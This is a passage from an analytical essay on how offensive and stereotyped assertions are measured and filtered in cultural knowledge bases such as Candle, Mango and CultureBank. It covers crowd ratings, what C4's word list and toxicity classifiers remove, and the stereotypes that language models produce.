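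Counting an assertion as offensive when any one of three workers objects gives a higher rate than asking a single person. If the three judged independently and each objected to 6.4 percent of StereoKG's assertions, 1 − (1 − 0.064)³, or 18 percent, would be counted as offensive. If they always agreed, each would have objected to 18 percent. The average worker therefore objected to between 6 and 18 percent.

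The rule also counts careless clicks, but the workers who saw Candle's assertions must have made few of them. Only one assertion in each sample of 100 was marked offensive, so at least 297 of the 300 judgements for each sample were "inoffensive".

The workers did not agree well on quality. Fleiss' kappa was 0.26 for plausibility, 0.25 for whether an assertion set a culture apart, and 0.13 for whether they had heard it before. Nguyen and colleagues give no figure for offensiveness, but agreement on it may have been better, since the people who judged COMeT's triples for Mehrabi and colleagues reached about 0.65 on whether a triple was neutral.

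Even with such poor agreement, the gap in plausibility between StereoKG and Candle is too large to dismiss, and it may explain some of the gap in offensiveness. People may object to a claim about a nationality partly because they think it is false, so a more accurate collection could offend less even if nobody had filtered it for prejudice.

### What 100 assertions can show

The upper limit for Candle is the true rate at which a sample of 100 would have only a 2.5 percent chance of containing one offensive assertion or none. It is the solution of this equation:

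(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.025

The solution is p = 0.0545, or about 5 percent. The other limits come from the same kind of calculation. They account for chance in which assertions were sampled, but not in which workers judged them.

Candle's interval doesn't overlap with Quasimodo's or StereoKG's. If Candle and Quasimodo had the same true rate, a gap this large would occur in only about one in a thousand such comparisons. The size of the fall is much less certain. The observed difference of 12 percentage points is compatible with a true difference of about 5 to 20 points, and Quasimodo's true rate could be anything from twice to a hundred times Candle's.

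The samples are too small to show whether StereoKG is worse than Quasimodo, or whether Candle is better than the collection by Acharya and colleagues.

A second evaluation gives a more precise rate for Candle. Nguyen and colleagues had workers judge 500 assertions from all 196 countries, 100 for each of the five facets. Again, 1 percent were offensive, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.3 percent.

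### Other possible causes

The second evaluation also included sentences by GPT-3, which the researchers had asked to write 20 short sentences about, for example, notable clothing habits in China. Workers marked 1 percent of a sample of 500 GPT-3 sentences as offensive, the same as for Candle, although the GPT-3 sentences had not been through Candle's filters.

| Collection | Source | Topics | Candle's filters | Offensive |
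|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoKG | questions and remarks on Reddit and Twitter | any | no | 18% |
| Quasimodo | search suggestions and forum questions | any | no | 13% |
| Acharya and colleagues | crowd workers' answers | rituals | no | 2% |
| GPT-3 | the model's answers | food, drinks, clothing, rituals, traditions | no | 1% |
| Candle | cleaned web pages | food, drinks, clothing, rituals, traditions | yes | 1% |

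All three collections with low rates are about customs, and only one of them used Candle's filters. The two with high rates accept any topic and consist largely of rewritten questions. Either the choice of topics or the source alone could therefore explain the whole pattern. Separating the two explanations would require a collection of questions about customs, or one of ordinary web sentences on any topic, and the comparison includes neither.

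Nguyen and colleagues describe StereoKG and Quasimodo as taken from raw social media, although most of Quasimodo came from Google's suggestions. They also blame StereoKG's inappropriate assertions on a lack of proper filtering. But Deshpande and colleagues built StereoKG to collect stereotypes, so it is a poor baseline for measuring what filters achieve.

The GPT-3 result shows that a rate of 1 percent is possible without Candle's filters. It doesn't show that filters are useless on web text, because GPT-3 writes new sentences instead of copying what people have posted. Its sentences were also rather bland, such as "Shoes are also very important in Chinese culture." Workers rated them 0.73 out of 2 for how well they set a culture apart, compared with 0.89 for Candle's.

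The topic classifier that restricts Candle to customs is also a filter, but any reduction it brings in offensive statements would come from the decision to collect only customs, not from an ability to recognise prejudice. A project that needed assertions about how people work or bring up children could run the same classifier with new topics and get a much higher rate of offensive statements.

The format may also account for part of the fall. Candle's assertions are about twice as long as those of StereoKG and Quasimodo, which leaves room for an explanation. One example is that the Chinese wear white at funerals, and that white is associated with mourning. A triple would leave out the reason and might sound like a remark about a strange habit.

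Candle's sentences and summaries both scored 1 percent, so clustering shows no measurable benefit. However, the sentences came from clusters that had survived the final checks, so nobody rated the material that clustering removed. The samples were also far too small to detect an improvement on 1 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent would have required about 4,700 assertions from each version.

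### A later comparison that included stereotypes

In the Mango study, Nguyen and colleagues compared some of the same collections, this time using 300 assertions from each and including religions. Workers scored an assertion 0 if it was offensive, prejudiced or inappropriate, 1 if it was neutral but might perpetuate stereotypes, and 2 if it was neutral and did not perpetuate them. StereoKG averaged 0.85, Quasimodo 1.22 and Candle 1.54.

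Candle again scored highest of the three. But Quasimodo, which has none of Candle's filters, scored 0.37 higher than StereoKG, while Candle scored 0.32 higher than Quasimodo. Differences in source and purpose can evidently change the score as much as all the differences between Candle and Quasimodo.

Candle's average rating of 1.54, which is 0.46 below the maximum, also reflects reservations that the offensiveness rate leaves out. If all the ratings below the maximum were 0, they would make up 23 percent of the total, and if they were all 1, 46 percent. So workers had some reservation in at least 23 percent of their ratings, probably most often that the assertion might perpetuate a stereotype. Agreement was low here too (0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect), so some of these ratings may be noise. Even so, the 1 percent offensiveness rate does not mean that only one assertion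 in a hundred is a stereotype.

### Religions and occupations

Nguyen and colleagues also had workers rate 100 assertions from each of three domains (geography, religions and occupations) for plausibility, familiarity and distinctiveness, but not for offensiveness. Average plausibility was almost the same across the domains, at 1.52, 1.51 and 1.59. These scores are weak evidence about prejudice, because people can find prejudiced statements plausible.

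Assertions about religions and occupations make up 442,357 of Candle's 1.1 million, or about 39 percent. Offensive statements could well be more common among them than among assertions about countries because of the broad "Other" category.

The choice of annotators also limits the result for countries. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most workers on Mechanical Turk are from the United States and India. Outsiders therefore probably judged many of the assertions about China, Germany and France, and they may have missed things that would offend people from those countries.

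### An experiment that would separate the causes

Neither the paper nor the dissertation reports a test in which the researchers switched off a filter and measured the offensiveness rate again. Such a test is called an ablation. For Candle, it could start from unfiltered text, since C4 is also available in an unfiltered version, as Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) mention in *What Are They Filtering Out?*

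Researchers would test every combination of four parts of the system, each switched on or off: the word list, the grammatical rules, the topic classifier, and the clustering with its final checks. This requires 2⁴, or 16, versions. Switching off only one part at a time could hide a part's effect, because two parts may remove the same offensive statements. If the topic classifier and the clustering both caught a statement, it would still be removed with either one switched off, and neither would appear to have contributed.

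People would then rate a random sample from each version without knowing which version it came from. The study would need about 770 assertions per version to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 percent from one of 3 percent. Rating each assertion three times for all 16 versions would cost about $3,700 plus Amazon's fees, at the 10 cents per rating that Nguyen and colleagues paid. The samples should include assertions about religions and occupations, and some raters should belong to the groups concerned.

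Researchers could run two easier tests on the existing collections. They could apply Candle's topic classifier to Quasimodo and StereoKG and have people rate only the assertions about customs. If the offensiveness rate fell to around 1 percent, the choice of topics would be the likely explanation. They could also rewrite a sample of triples as longer sentences, without changing the claims, to see whether the format affects the ratings.

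### What later studies have tested

Nobody appears to have run the full experiment on a cultural knowledge base. Mehrabi and colleagues came closest by testing COMeT with and without filtering while keeping the rest of the system the same, but they used a different filter, and COMeT generates its own triples.

Shi and colleagues filtered CultureBank directly for offensive and controversial content, partly with a classifier that was 77 percent accurate on 117 test examples. They evaluated whether descriptions in the finished collection were well formed, traceable and meaningful, but did not compare offensiveness before and after filtering. Tonga and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of cultural assertions, but they varied the language of extraction rather than the filtering.

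The missing experiment would test each filter separately on the same text. Stranisci and Hardmeier did this with seven filters, but on ordinary web pages. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents from a 2024 web crawl and looked at passages that mentioned identifiable people. The filters were two word lists, three classifiers for toxic language, and two quality filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit.

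The filters differed in what they flagged as harmful. The word list used for C4 mostly matched sexual terms, while the other list more often matched words connected with racism and misogyny. Of the sentences that one toxicity classifier flagged, another flagged only 35.8 percent. An offensiveness rate measured after applying one of these filters may therefore not hold for another.

The quality filters removed a smaller share of the sentences flagged by word lists or toxicity classifiers than random removal would have. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85 percent of all sentences but 90.5 percent of the flagged ones. The filter based on Reddit links kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69.3 percent of the flagged ones, which raised the flagged sentences' share of the remaining text by about a quarter. Stranisci and Hardmeier relied on automated flags rather than people's judgments of what is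 offensive, so these figures are only a rough guide. But Candle's grammatical rules also select for quality rather than decency, and they too may have raised the share of offensive sentences.

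## What legitimate content do the filters remove?

GenericsKB's grammatical rules, if used unchanged, would have removed the sentence "The Chinese use chopsticks to eat their food" from Candle. One rule rejects sentences that open with a determiner, such as "the" or "this". The rule suits GenericsKB, which covers general things like trees and birds, because a sentence beginning with "The tree" is probably about one particular tree. But "the Chinese" is an ordinary way to refer to a whole people. Nguyen and colleagues therefore dropped the rule for places, which also kept "The currywurst is a traditional German fast food dish".

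Two other rules have exceptions. The ban on past-tense verbs keeps out anecdotes, but it is relaxed for the traditions facet because it would also remove traditions that have died out. The ban on sentences that name a person suits places and occupations, but it has an exception for religions because it would otherwise remove sentences about Buddha or Jesus.

Exceptions like these also let through some of the unwanted statements that the rules blocked. Without the determiner rule, "The X are dishonest" passes this step along with the sentence about chopsticks, so a later step, most likely the topic classifier, has to remove the stereotype.

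The remaining rules probably still keep some customs out of Candle. Many customs are prohibitions or duties, which people often express with "not" or "should", as in "Hindus do not eat beef" or "Visitors should take off their shoes". GenericsKB's rules reject both forms, and Nguyen and colleagues don't mention either rule among their examples of exceptions. Candle can still extract the custom about beef if somebody has written "Hindus avoid beef".

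### What the word list took out of C4

Because C4's blocklist discards whole pages, a page about birth customs would be lost for a single mention of the baby's sex.

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 pages the list had removed and used a program to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The other 69 percent of pages may still include harmful ones, since a page about politics can be full of slurs.

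The researchers also searched for 22 sets of words for gender identities, sexual orientations, races and religions, and calculated how strongly each was associated with removal. The association was strongest for sexual orientations. They then read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22 percent of the pages with "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages were offensive or sexual, though the sample is so small that either percentage could be off by more than ten points.

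The largest differences were between varieties of English. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on 60 million tweets, which had learned from American census data what wording is typical of areas with different ethnic populations. It assigned each page to its most likely variety:

| Variety of English | Pages the list removed | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
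| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The gap is probably too wide to be entirely an error, though a model trained on tweets may misclassify ordinary web pages. One likely reason for the gap is that the list applies regardless of who is speaking. It includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and Dodge and colleagues cite research showing that people find the word less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one.

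African American English was already rare before the list was applied, so the list is not the main reason so little of it is left in C4. Calculated backwards from the table, its share of the pages fell from about 0.11 percent to 0.07 percent when the list was applied.

### Why a smaller remainder matters more

A knowledge base built from the filtered text has fewer statements by members of the affected group, and probably fewer about the group. Customs that only a few people have written about are the most likely to be lost, because Candle summarises only clusters of at least three sentences. Suppose four pages each contain one sentence about a custom, and the list removes each page independently. The chance that fewer than three sentences survive is about 2 percent if the list removes 6.2 percent of such pages, and about 56 percent if it removes 42 percent.

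The prejudiced statements that the list misses also make up a larger share of the remaining text. Suppose there are 100 sentences about each of two groups, and 10 in each set are prejudiced but worded politely enough to pass the list. If the list removes 6 of the other sentences about the first group and 42 of those about the second, the prejudiced share rises from 10 percent to about 11 percent for the first group and 17 percent for the second. A reader would then get a worse impression of the second group, even though the original text was no more prejudiced against it.

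Filters that have nothing to do with offensiveness can have the same effect. C4 keeps a page only if a language detector gives it at least a 99 percent probability of being in English. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested this detector and nine other filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. All four language detectors gave lower scores to pages from Asia, even after the researchers controlled for topic. One of the other detectors was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

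Some of the low-scoring pages were partly in another language. Others were in English, but the detectors mistook it for another language because the text contained names of local people, products and places. Pages about a country's food are full of such names, so the filter may drop an Osaka cook's English-language page about local dishes and keep a British tourist's account of the same meal. This would add to the over-representation of outsiders.

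### How much each group loses

Stranisci and Hardmeier tried to measure such losses for several filters. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to see how developers remove harmful text from training data. They found eight approaches, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of banned websites and using only trusted sources. The developers of ten models or model families, including GPT-4 and Claude, didn't mention any approach in their reports, and most developers don't publish their filtering programs. People who mine text that someone else has filtered may therefore be unable to find out what was removed.

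The researchers searched their five samples of web pages for people's names and matched these with a collection of 10.8 million people whose gender and origin are recorded in Wikidata. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. The table shows the percentage of these mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" refers roughly to people from formerly colonised countries and to minorities such as African Americans.

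| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| List of racist and misogynist terms | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
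| Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, and Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically make women less visible. The effect is small, though. Women accounted for 21.5 percent of mentions before filtering and 21.2 percent after filtering with C4's word list. The filter based on Reddit links instead raised their share to 24.7 percent.

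Losing some of this text also matters little. Among Western women, the word lists and toxicity classifiers most often removed text about pornographic actors, which suggests that much of the deleted text was pornography. The test covers only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, so it doesn't measure how the filters affect sentences about nurses or Muslims in general.

A follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, also searched for general words for genders and nationalities. Among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, C4's word list flagged 76.8 percent of those about transgender people and 48.5 percent of those about people who aren't transgender. The figures were 61.4 percent for women and 47.3 percent for men. These percentages cover only sentences that some filter had flagged, so they don't show how likely an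 ordinary sentence about a transgender person is to be removed.

The list also flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences about Central Americans in this set, while a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities flagged only 0.4 percent. The list's rate may be so high because the sentences came mostly from one kind of page, perhaps sexual advertising, rather than from usual writing about Central America.

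### Sixty-seven wrong deletions in a hundred

A classifier aimed at prejudice should do less damage than a word list, but that depends on its precision. Of every 100 statements it flags, the number it flags wrongly is:

100 × (1 − precision)

The regard classifier that Mehrabi and colleagues tested had a precision of about one third for prejudice, so 67 of every 100 statements deleted because it flagged them would be acceptable. For the sentiment program, which had a precision a little above one half, the figure would be about 46.

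These figures may overstate the programs' precision, because precision falls when prejudiced statements are rarer than they were in the labelled sample. The following table shows this effect in 1,000 statements, using a hypothetical classifier that finds 80 percent of prejudiced statements and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others.

| Prejudiced statements | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Wrong deletions per 100 |
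|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 33 |
| 60 | 48 | 94 | 66 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 93 |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. A collection that earlier filters have cleaned is like the last row, so adding another automatic filter could remove mostly good material.

The losses may also affect the groups for which a cultural knowledge base is most useful. When Mehrabi and colleagues trained COMeT on filtered triples, the quality of its output fell by about 11 points for nationalities and 10 for religions, but did not fall for professions.

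### Discrimination, funerals and praise

Filters are especially likely to remove descriptions of prejudice because they contain the same words as the prejudice itself. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, using pairs of hateful statements and expert-written replies. One reply traces the claim that Jews are greedy to medieval stereotypes. The writer mentions the claim without asserting it, but a classifier that reacts to the wording may treat the reply the same way as the hateful statement.

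The table shows how often some of the programs wrongly flagged a reply as hate speech, and how often they missed a hateful statement.

| Program | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

ToxiGen HateBERT would have deleted about a quarter of the replies and kept more than three quarters of the hateful statements. GPT-4 did best, and current models may do better. The models also had to classify each text as using harmful language or only mentioning it. GPT-4 flagged 15.8 percent of the replies to hate speech and misinformation that it misclassified, compared with 4.5 percent of those it classified correctly. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

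The replies are valuable to a knowledge base because they identify a belief as a stereotype, which a bare triple can't do. A plain statement that a minority often faces discrimination when looking for housing is also useful and may be true, but a program that measures polarity could mark it as unfavourable to the minority.

Unpleasant subjects cause similar mistakes. A sentiment program would probably rate Candle's assertion about white clothes at Chinese funerals as negative, because it mentions funerals and mourning. The same could happen to accurate statements about animal sacrifice, fasting or dangerous jobs.

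A filter that keeps only neutral statements, as the one by Mehrabi and colleagues did, can remove accurate praise. Candle contains the assertion "Firefighters run into burning buildings to save lives," which is flattering but also a fair description of the job. Deleting it because it is positive would leave the collection with statements about firefighters' equipment but none about the purpose of their work.

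In the 2026 study, Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences and explain what harm could come from keeping or removing each. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters had flagged. Their most common reason, given for 76 sentences, was that the text contained practical information. For example, a toxicity classifier had flagged a medical description of how to examine a wart. Other reasons included political viewpoints (54 sentences), the representation of a group (37) and first-person testimony (16).

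The 88.5 percent is not a general error rate for the filters, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and other safety programs disagreed. Two students also can't represent everyone a sentence might offend. Losing testimony matters less for Candle than for a language model, because Candle's rules against pronouns would exclude most of it anyway.

### Is a kept slur worse than a lost custom?

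Someone could accept all these figures and still prefer to filter. A chatbot that repeats a slur to thousands of users does far more harm than one that doesn't know about a wedding custom. A popular custom also appears in many sentences, so a filter can remove a few of them without losing the custom. And as Lucy and colleagues point out, some people don't want their pages in a training collection.

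How strong this argument is depends on the classifier's precision. Let K be the harm of keeping a prejudiced statement, L the harm of losing an acceptable one, and p the precision. Deleting everything the classifier flags is better than keeping it all if:

p × K > (1 − p) × L

At a precision of one third, this holds if K is more than twice L. At a precision of about 7.5 percent, as in the last row of the imaginary example, K has to be more than 12 times L. A slur easily meets either condition, but a mild generalisation about punctuality probably doesn't meet the second.

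The argument therefore supports deleting sentences with unambiguous slurs, but gives much less support to deleting everything that a polarity classifier rates as negative. It also doesn't require discarding whole pages. Candle works with single sentences, so it could delete only those that match a word list, although it would then keep any milder insults on the page. L also differs between groups. Losing one of 5,000 sentences about Italian food does no damage, but losing one of four about a small country's food may remove a custom altogether.

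### Labelling and review

The inequality covers only deleting and keeping, but a developer can also keep a statement and attach a warning to it. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, Llama 3's developers did something similar with training text. They detected toxic passages without removing them and used that information later.

Each assertion in a knowledge base could have the classifier's score and a label for the type of problem, such as a slur, a possible stereotype or a reported belief. A developer making a chatbot for children could then exclude everything with even a low score, while one training a hate-speech detector could keep it all. If a better classifier appears, the maintainers can score the assertions again, which they can't do with deleted sentences unless somebody has kept the original text.

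A program can ignore labels, just as it can ignore Quasimodo's field for negation, and load slurs along with descriptions of customs. Leaving flagged assertions out of the standard download and offering them in a separate file would be safer. The labels would also reproduce the classifier's mistakes, so a group whose harmless sentences it often flags would still be under-represented in the standard download.

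Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, labels text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", the last for text whose acceptability depends on context or policy. A knowledge base could delete the statements labeled unsafe and send only the controversial ones to human reviewers, which would be much less work than reviewing everything flagged. This would work only if the statements that need human judgment were labeled controversial, and a classifier that confuses mentioning a prejudice with expressing it may label legitimate statements unsafe with high confidence.

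Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish how often a word list flags text about different groups, and consult members of those groups about how the data represents them. Publishing the flagging rates would take fairly little work for a collection like Candle. The maintainers could count the sentences about each of the 386 places, religions and occupations before and after each filter, and look more closely wherever one group loses far more than the others.

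## Does taking the knowledge from a language model avoid the problem?

A language model can repeat prejudices from web text, often in politer words, because it learned about cultures largely from that text. This can happen even if someone building a knowledge base takes assertions only from the model and copies no insulting sentences from web pages.

Nguyen and colleagues took the knowledge in Mango, their 2024 collection, from a language model mainly to cover more groups. Candle's roughly 60,000 summaries cover about 400 groups, nearly all of them places, religions or occupations. For Mango, they also wanted groups such as teenage girls in Korea or French people of North African descent, about whom few web pages make general statements. They also expected a model to produce less spam and offensive material than a web crawl contains, because developers try to remove both from training text.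 GPT-3's sentences about customs had already drawn no more complaints than Candle's.

The same paper lists bias in training text among the reasons not to rely on a model's implicit knowledge. Writing the assertions down lets people read them and delete the biased ones before a program uses them, but it doesn't remove the bias by itself.

### How Mango questions GPT-3.5

Mango uses two kinds of prompt. One gives GPT-3.5 a concept, such as chopsticks, and asks for assertions about it in different cultures. The other gives a culture, such as Japan, and the model supplies the concept, such as tipping. This avoids pairing every concept with every culture, which would be expensive and often senseless. The program ran each prompt five times with a setting that makes answers vary. It also fed new concepts and cultures from the answers back into the prompts, so 286 starting cultures led to more than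 10,000 others. The model fees came to $112.

Each prompt includes five examples written by people, and each example contrasts at least two groups. One describes cars as important in the United States and Germany but a luxury in "poorer countries". The answers follow this pattern. GPT-3.5 wrote, for example, that chopsticks are standard in Japan and seen as exotic in Western countries. If stereotypes exaggerate the differences between groups, as Bordalo and colleagues argue, prompting for contrasts may well encourage stereotyping. Nobody has compared these prompts with prompts about a single culture.

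The prompts produced 581,563 distinct assertions. Filters, none of which checked for prejudice, cut these to 507,780 by removing assertions shorter than 2 words or longer than 25, those with more than one sentence, and those about a vaguely named group.

The filter for vague names may have made the collection's claims more sweeping. It rejects an assertion if the culture's name contains a word such as "some", "many", "few" or "certain", so it would remove a claim about "many Western countries" but keep the same claim about "Western countries". Mango has 5,788 assertions about "Western countries", more than about any single country except the United States. The filter's word list also includes "and", so as written it would exclude assertions about Trinidad and Tobago.

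The program then clustered similar concepts, similar cultures, and finally the assertions for each combination of the two. This gave 167,396 clusters of about three assertions on average, and GPT-3.5 wrote a sentence to represent each one. Candle summarises only clusters of at least three sentences, but Mango has no minimum, so a claim that the model made once can remain in the collection.

The last step can make a claim look more frequent than it was. In one cluster, GPT-3.5 described tipping in Japan as uncommon in nine answers, and in four of them it added that tipping may seem rude. The cluster's representative sentence includes both claims and lists a frequency of nine. Readers who apply that number to the whole sentence will overestimate how many answers mentioned rudeness.

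Nguyen and colleagues did not publish a separate offensiveness rate for Mango. On their combined score for stereotypes and offensive content, Mango scored 1.61 out of 2, only slightly above Candle's 1.54, though the difference was statistically significant. By the same calculation used for Candle, raters expressed some reservation in between 20 and 39 percent of their ratings for Mango, compared with between 23 and 46 percent for Candle. About a fifth of the raters said they were unfamiliar with the cultures concerned, and they were instructed to look things up online, where they could easily have found the same stereotypes.

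### Weddings and funerals in four countries

Tonga and colleagues wanted sequences of actions, because many customs consist of steps in a particular order. They asked GPT-4o for if-then statements about 65 topics, from breakfast to inheritance, in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. Each statement connects two actions by one of five relations, such as what the person will probably want to do next or what effect the action has on others.

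One statement about breakfast in Indonesia goes from looking for breakfast to finding soto ayam, a chicken soup. The program then expanded such statements over three rounds by having GPT-4o fill in the steps between the two actions and suggest what might happen afterwards. If a new action was very similar to an existing one, the program used the existing one instead. The researchers did this in English for all five countries and in the local language for the four where English isn't the main one. After removing duplicates and malformed statements, they had 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the other languages.

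For the stereotyping check, two native speakers assessed 30 statements about weddings and death for each of the four countries, in both languages. They judged whether each statement contained overgeneralised, stereotypical or unfair assumptions about people in that culture. The table also includes results from a larger check, on all subjects, of whether statements were specific to the country.

| Country and language | Stereotyped or unfair | Unsure | Specific to the country |
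|---|---|---|---|
| China, English | 0% | 0% | 80.8% |
| China, Chinese | 0% | 0% | 59.1% |
| Egypt, English | 0% | 0% | 56.9% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 3.3% | 3.3% | 13.4% |
| Indonesia, English | 1.7% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 5.0% | 5.0% | 42.1% |
| Japan, English | 8.3% | 0% | 72.7% |
| Japan, Japanese | 20.0% | 0% | 55.9% |

The percentages are consistent with 60 judgements in each row, so the 20 percent for Japanese would be 12 objections. Those could come from anywhere from six statements that both speakers rejected to twelve that only one rejected. Under the rule used for Candle, where one objection is enough to count a statement, the rate would be between 20 and 40 percent. The zeros are also uncertain, because the true rate could be as high as about 12 percent even with no objections to 30 statements.

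A statement that applies everywhere can hardly stereotype a country, so Egypt's low figure in Arabic is less reassuring. If the statements about weddings and death were no more specific than the rest, only about 8 of the 60 judgements were about something specific to Egypt, and there were two objections. But specific statements aren't necessarily stereotypes. The English statements about China were the most specific of all, and neither speaker objected to any of them.

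In all three countries where anyone objected, the local-language statements drew more objections than the English ones. This is surprising, since English text about Japan is more likely to come from outsiders. Safety training may work less well in languages other than English, or people may notice unfair assumptions more easily in their own language. The samples are so small that even the Japanese difference could be due to chance.

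Tonga and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often hedged its statements with "might" or "will likely". This is an advantage over Candle, whose grammatical rules favour unhedged sentences. But the program also joins statements into paths, and the English paths averaged about 10 to 18 steps, depending on the country. If each of ten steps held for 90 percent of the people who had reached it, only about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) would follow the whole path. A path can therefore make an uncommon sequence look like the normal way to marry or mourn, even when every step is fair. The stereotyping check covered only single statements.

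It also left out the subjects most likely to attract remarks about character, such as punctuality, cleanliness and how people handle money, so nobody assessed the extracted statements on those subjects for stereotypes. Tonga and colleagues say that detecting bias was not the focus of their work, and they recommend larger audits on more subjects. They advise against treating the extracted material as a formal dataset, or using it in production systems without carefully considering its risks, including reinforced stereotypes. *AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the lead researcher's university, calls models unreliable archives for the same reason.

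### Why polite models still generalise

Safety training seems to work best on open hostility. Cheng and colleagues' results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fit this, since the insults disappeared but the stereotypes remained. Tests since 2025 suggest that newer models still produce stereotypes, and that the amount depends heavily on the request.

Just naming a culture in the prompt can change how stereotypical a model's answers are. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, gave models 24 open-ended tasks, such as writing a recipe for a local dish or inventing a holiday. They presented each task with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and used GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers and pick the one that relied more on stereotypes. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Higher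 scores mean more stereotypical answers.

| Language of the task | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.011 | 0.125 |
| English | 0.008 | 0.403 |
| French | 0.006 | 0.192 |
| Russian | 0.008 | 0.158 |
| Turkish | 0.003 | 0.222 |

Part of this difference is unavoidable, because an answer that doesn't mention Turkey is unlikely to stereotype Turks. But anyone building a cultural knowledge base has to ask about particular cultures, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for them. The judge was also a language model, and the researchers recommend a study with people from the cultures concerned.

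Naming the country also made the answers more alike in all five models tested, though for GPT-4o the average similarity rose only from 0.317 to 0.324. Mango uses repetition as a sign that an assertion is important, so if a model repeatedly produces the same few ideas about Turkey, those ideas will get high frequencies regardless of how many other things Turkish people do.

Veselovsky and colleagues also tested a way of getting cultural answers without naming the culture. They recorded the model's internal activity with and without the sentence about the country, averaged the difference, and added it while the model was answering. This lowered the stereotype score in four of the five languages, including English (from 0.403 to 0.156), but raised it in French (from 0.192 to 0.267). The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so Mango's builders could not have used it with GPT-3.5,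 which they could reach only through OpenAI's paid service.

How strongly a model stereotypes also depends on the form of the request. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compares the same models on different tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had a stereotype score of 0.156 when judging how plausible answers were, but 0.871 when completing sentences. All the models scored close to the maximum of 1 on fill-in-the-blank questions. Eliciting assertions is more like completing a sentence than judging one, so a model's good result on a question-answering test is weak evidence about the knowledge base it would write.

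Some prejudices also get less attention from test makers than others. In the sentence-completion task of *Redirected, Not Removed*, stereotypes appeared in 69 percent of cases about social class and 55 percent of those about caste, compared with 42 percent for religion and 36 percent for race. Religion and race have the most tests, and developers may have concentrated on what those tests measure. A collection with thousands of assertions about India would need a separate check for caste.

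*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) gives some support to the idea that safety training carries over poorly between languages. The study used 8,400 prompts to have four models, including GPT-4o, write debates in seven languages. The debates contained stereotypes about gender, religion, terrorism and development, which were more severe in languages with less training text. This could help explain the higher local-language figures that Tonga and colleagues found, but Japanese and Chinese have plenty of text, and the Chinese statements drew no objections.

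Keeping only the assertions on which several models agree should remove some invented customs, but probably not many stereotypes. *StereoTales* (2026) tested 23 models on open-ended writing, and every one produced a substantial number of harmful associations. These were largely the same across models, probably because the models share training text and alignment methods. Larger or more capable models did not produce fewer.

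Researchers designed these tests to bring out stereotypes, whereas Mango's prompts cover topics like tea and tipping. We therefore can't use the scores to estimate what share of a knowledge base is prejudiced. But given these scores, using a stronger model or checking the output with another model is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Keeping the model but starting from people's comments

CultureBank, the 2024 collection from TikTok and Reddit, uses language models to process what people have written, not as the source of the knowledge. Shi and colleagues started with 720,000 English TikTok comments, and a small classifier kept about 400,000 that concerned culture. Meta's Llama-2-70B model then filled in a form for each custom mentioned, with fields for the group, the setting, who does what to whom, and whether the commenter agrees. Other programs clustered the forms and summarised the clusters.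 A similar process on Reddit brought the total to about 23,000 descriptions.

Unlike Mango, CultureBank was moderated for offensive and controversial content. Shi and colleagues removed anything that scored above 0.2 on any of six Perspective scales, such as insult, threat and attacks on identity. They also trained a classifier on 800 labelled examples to detect subtler material. People reviewed only what the classifier or a keyword list had flagged, so they could not catch a stereotype that both had missed.

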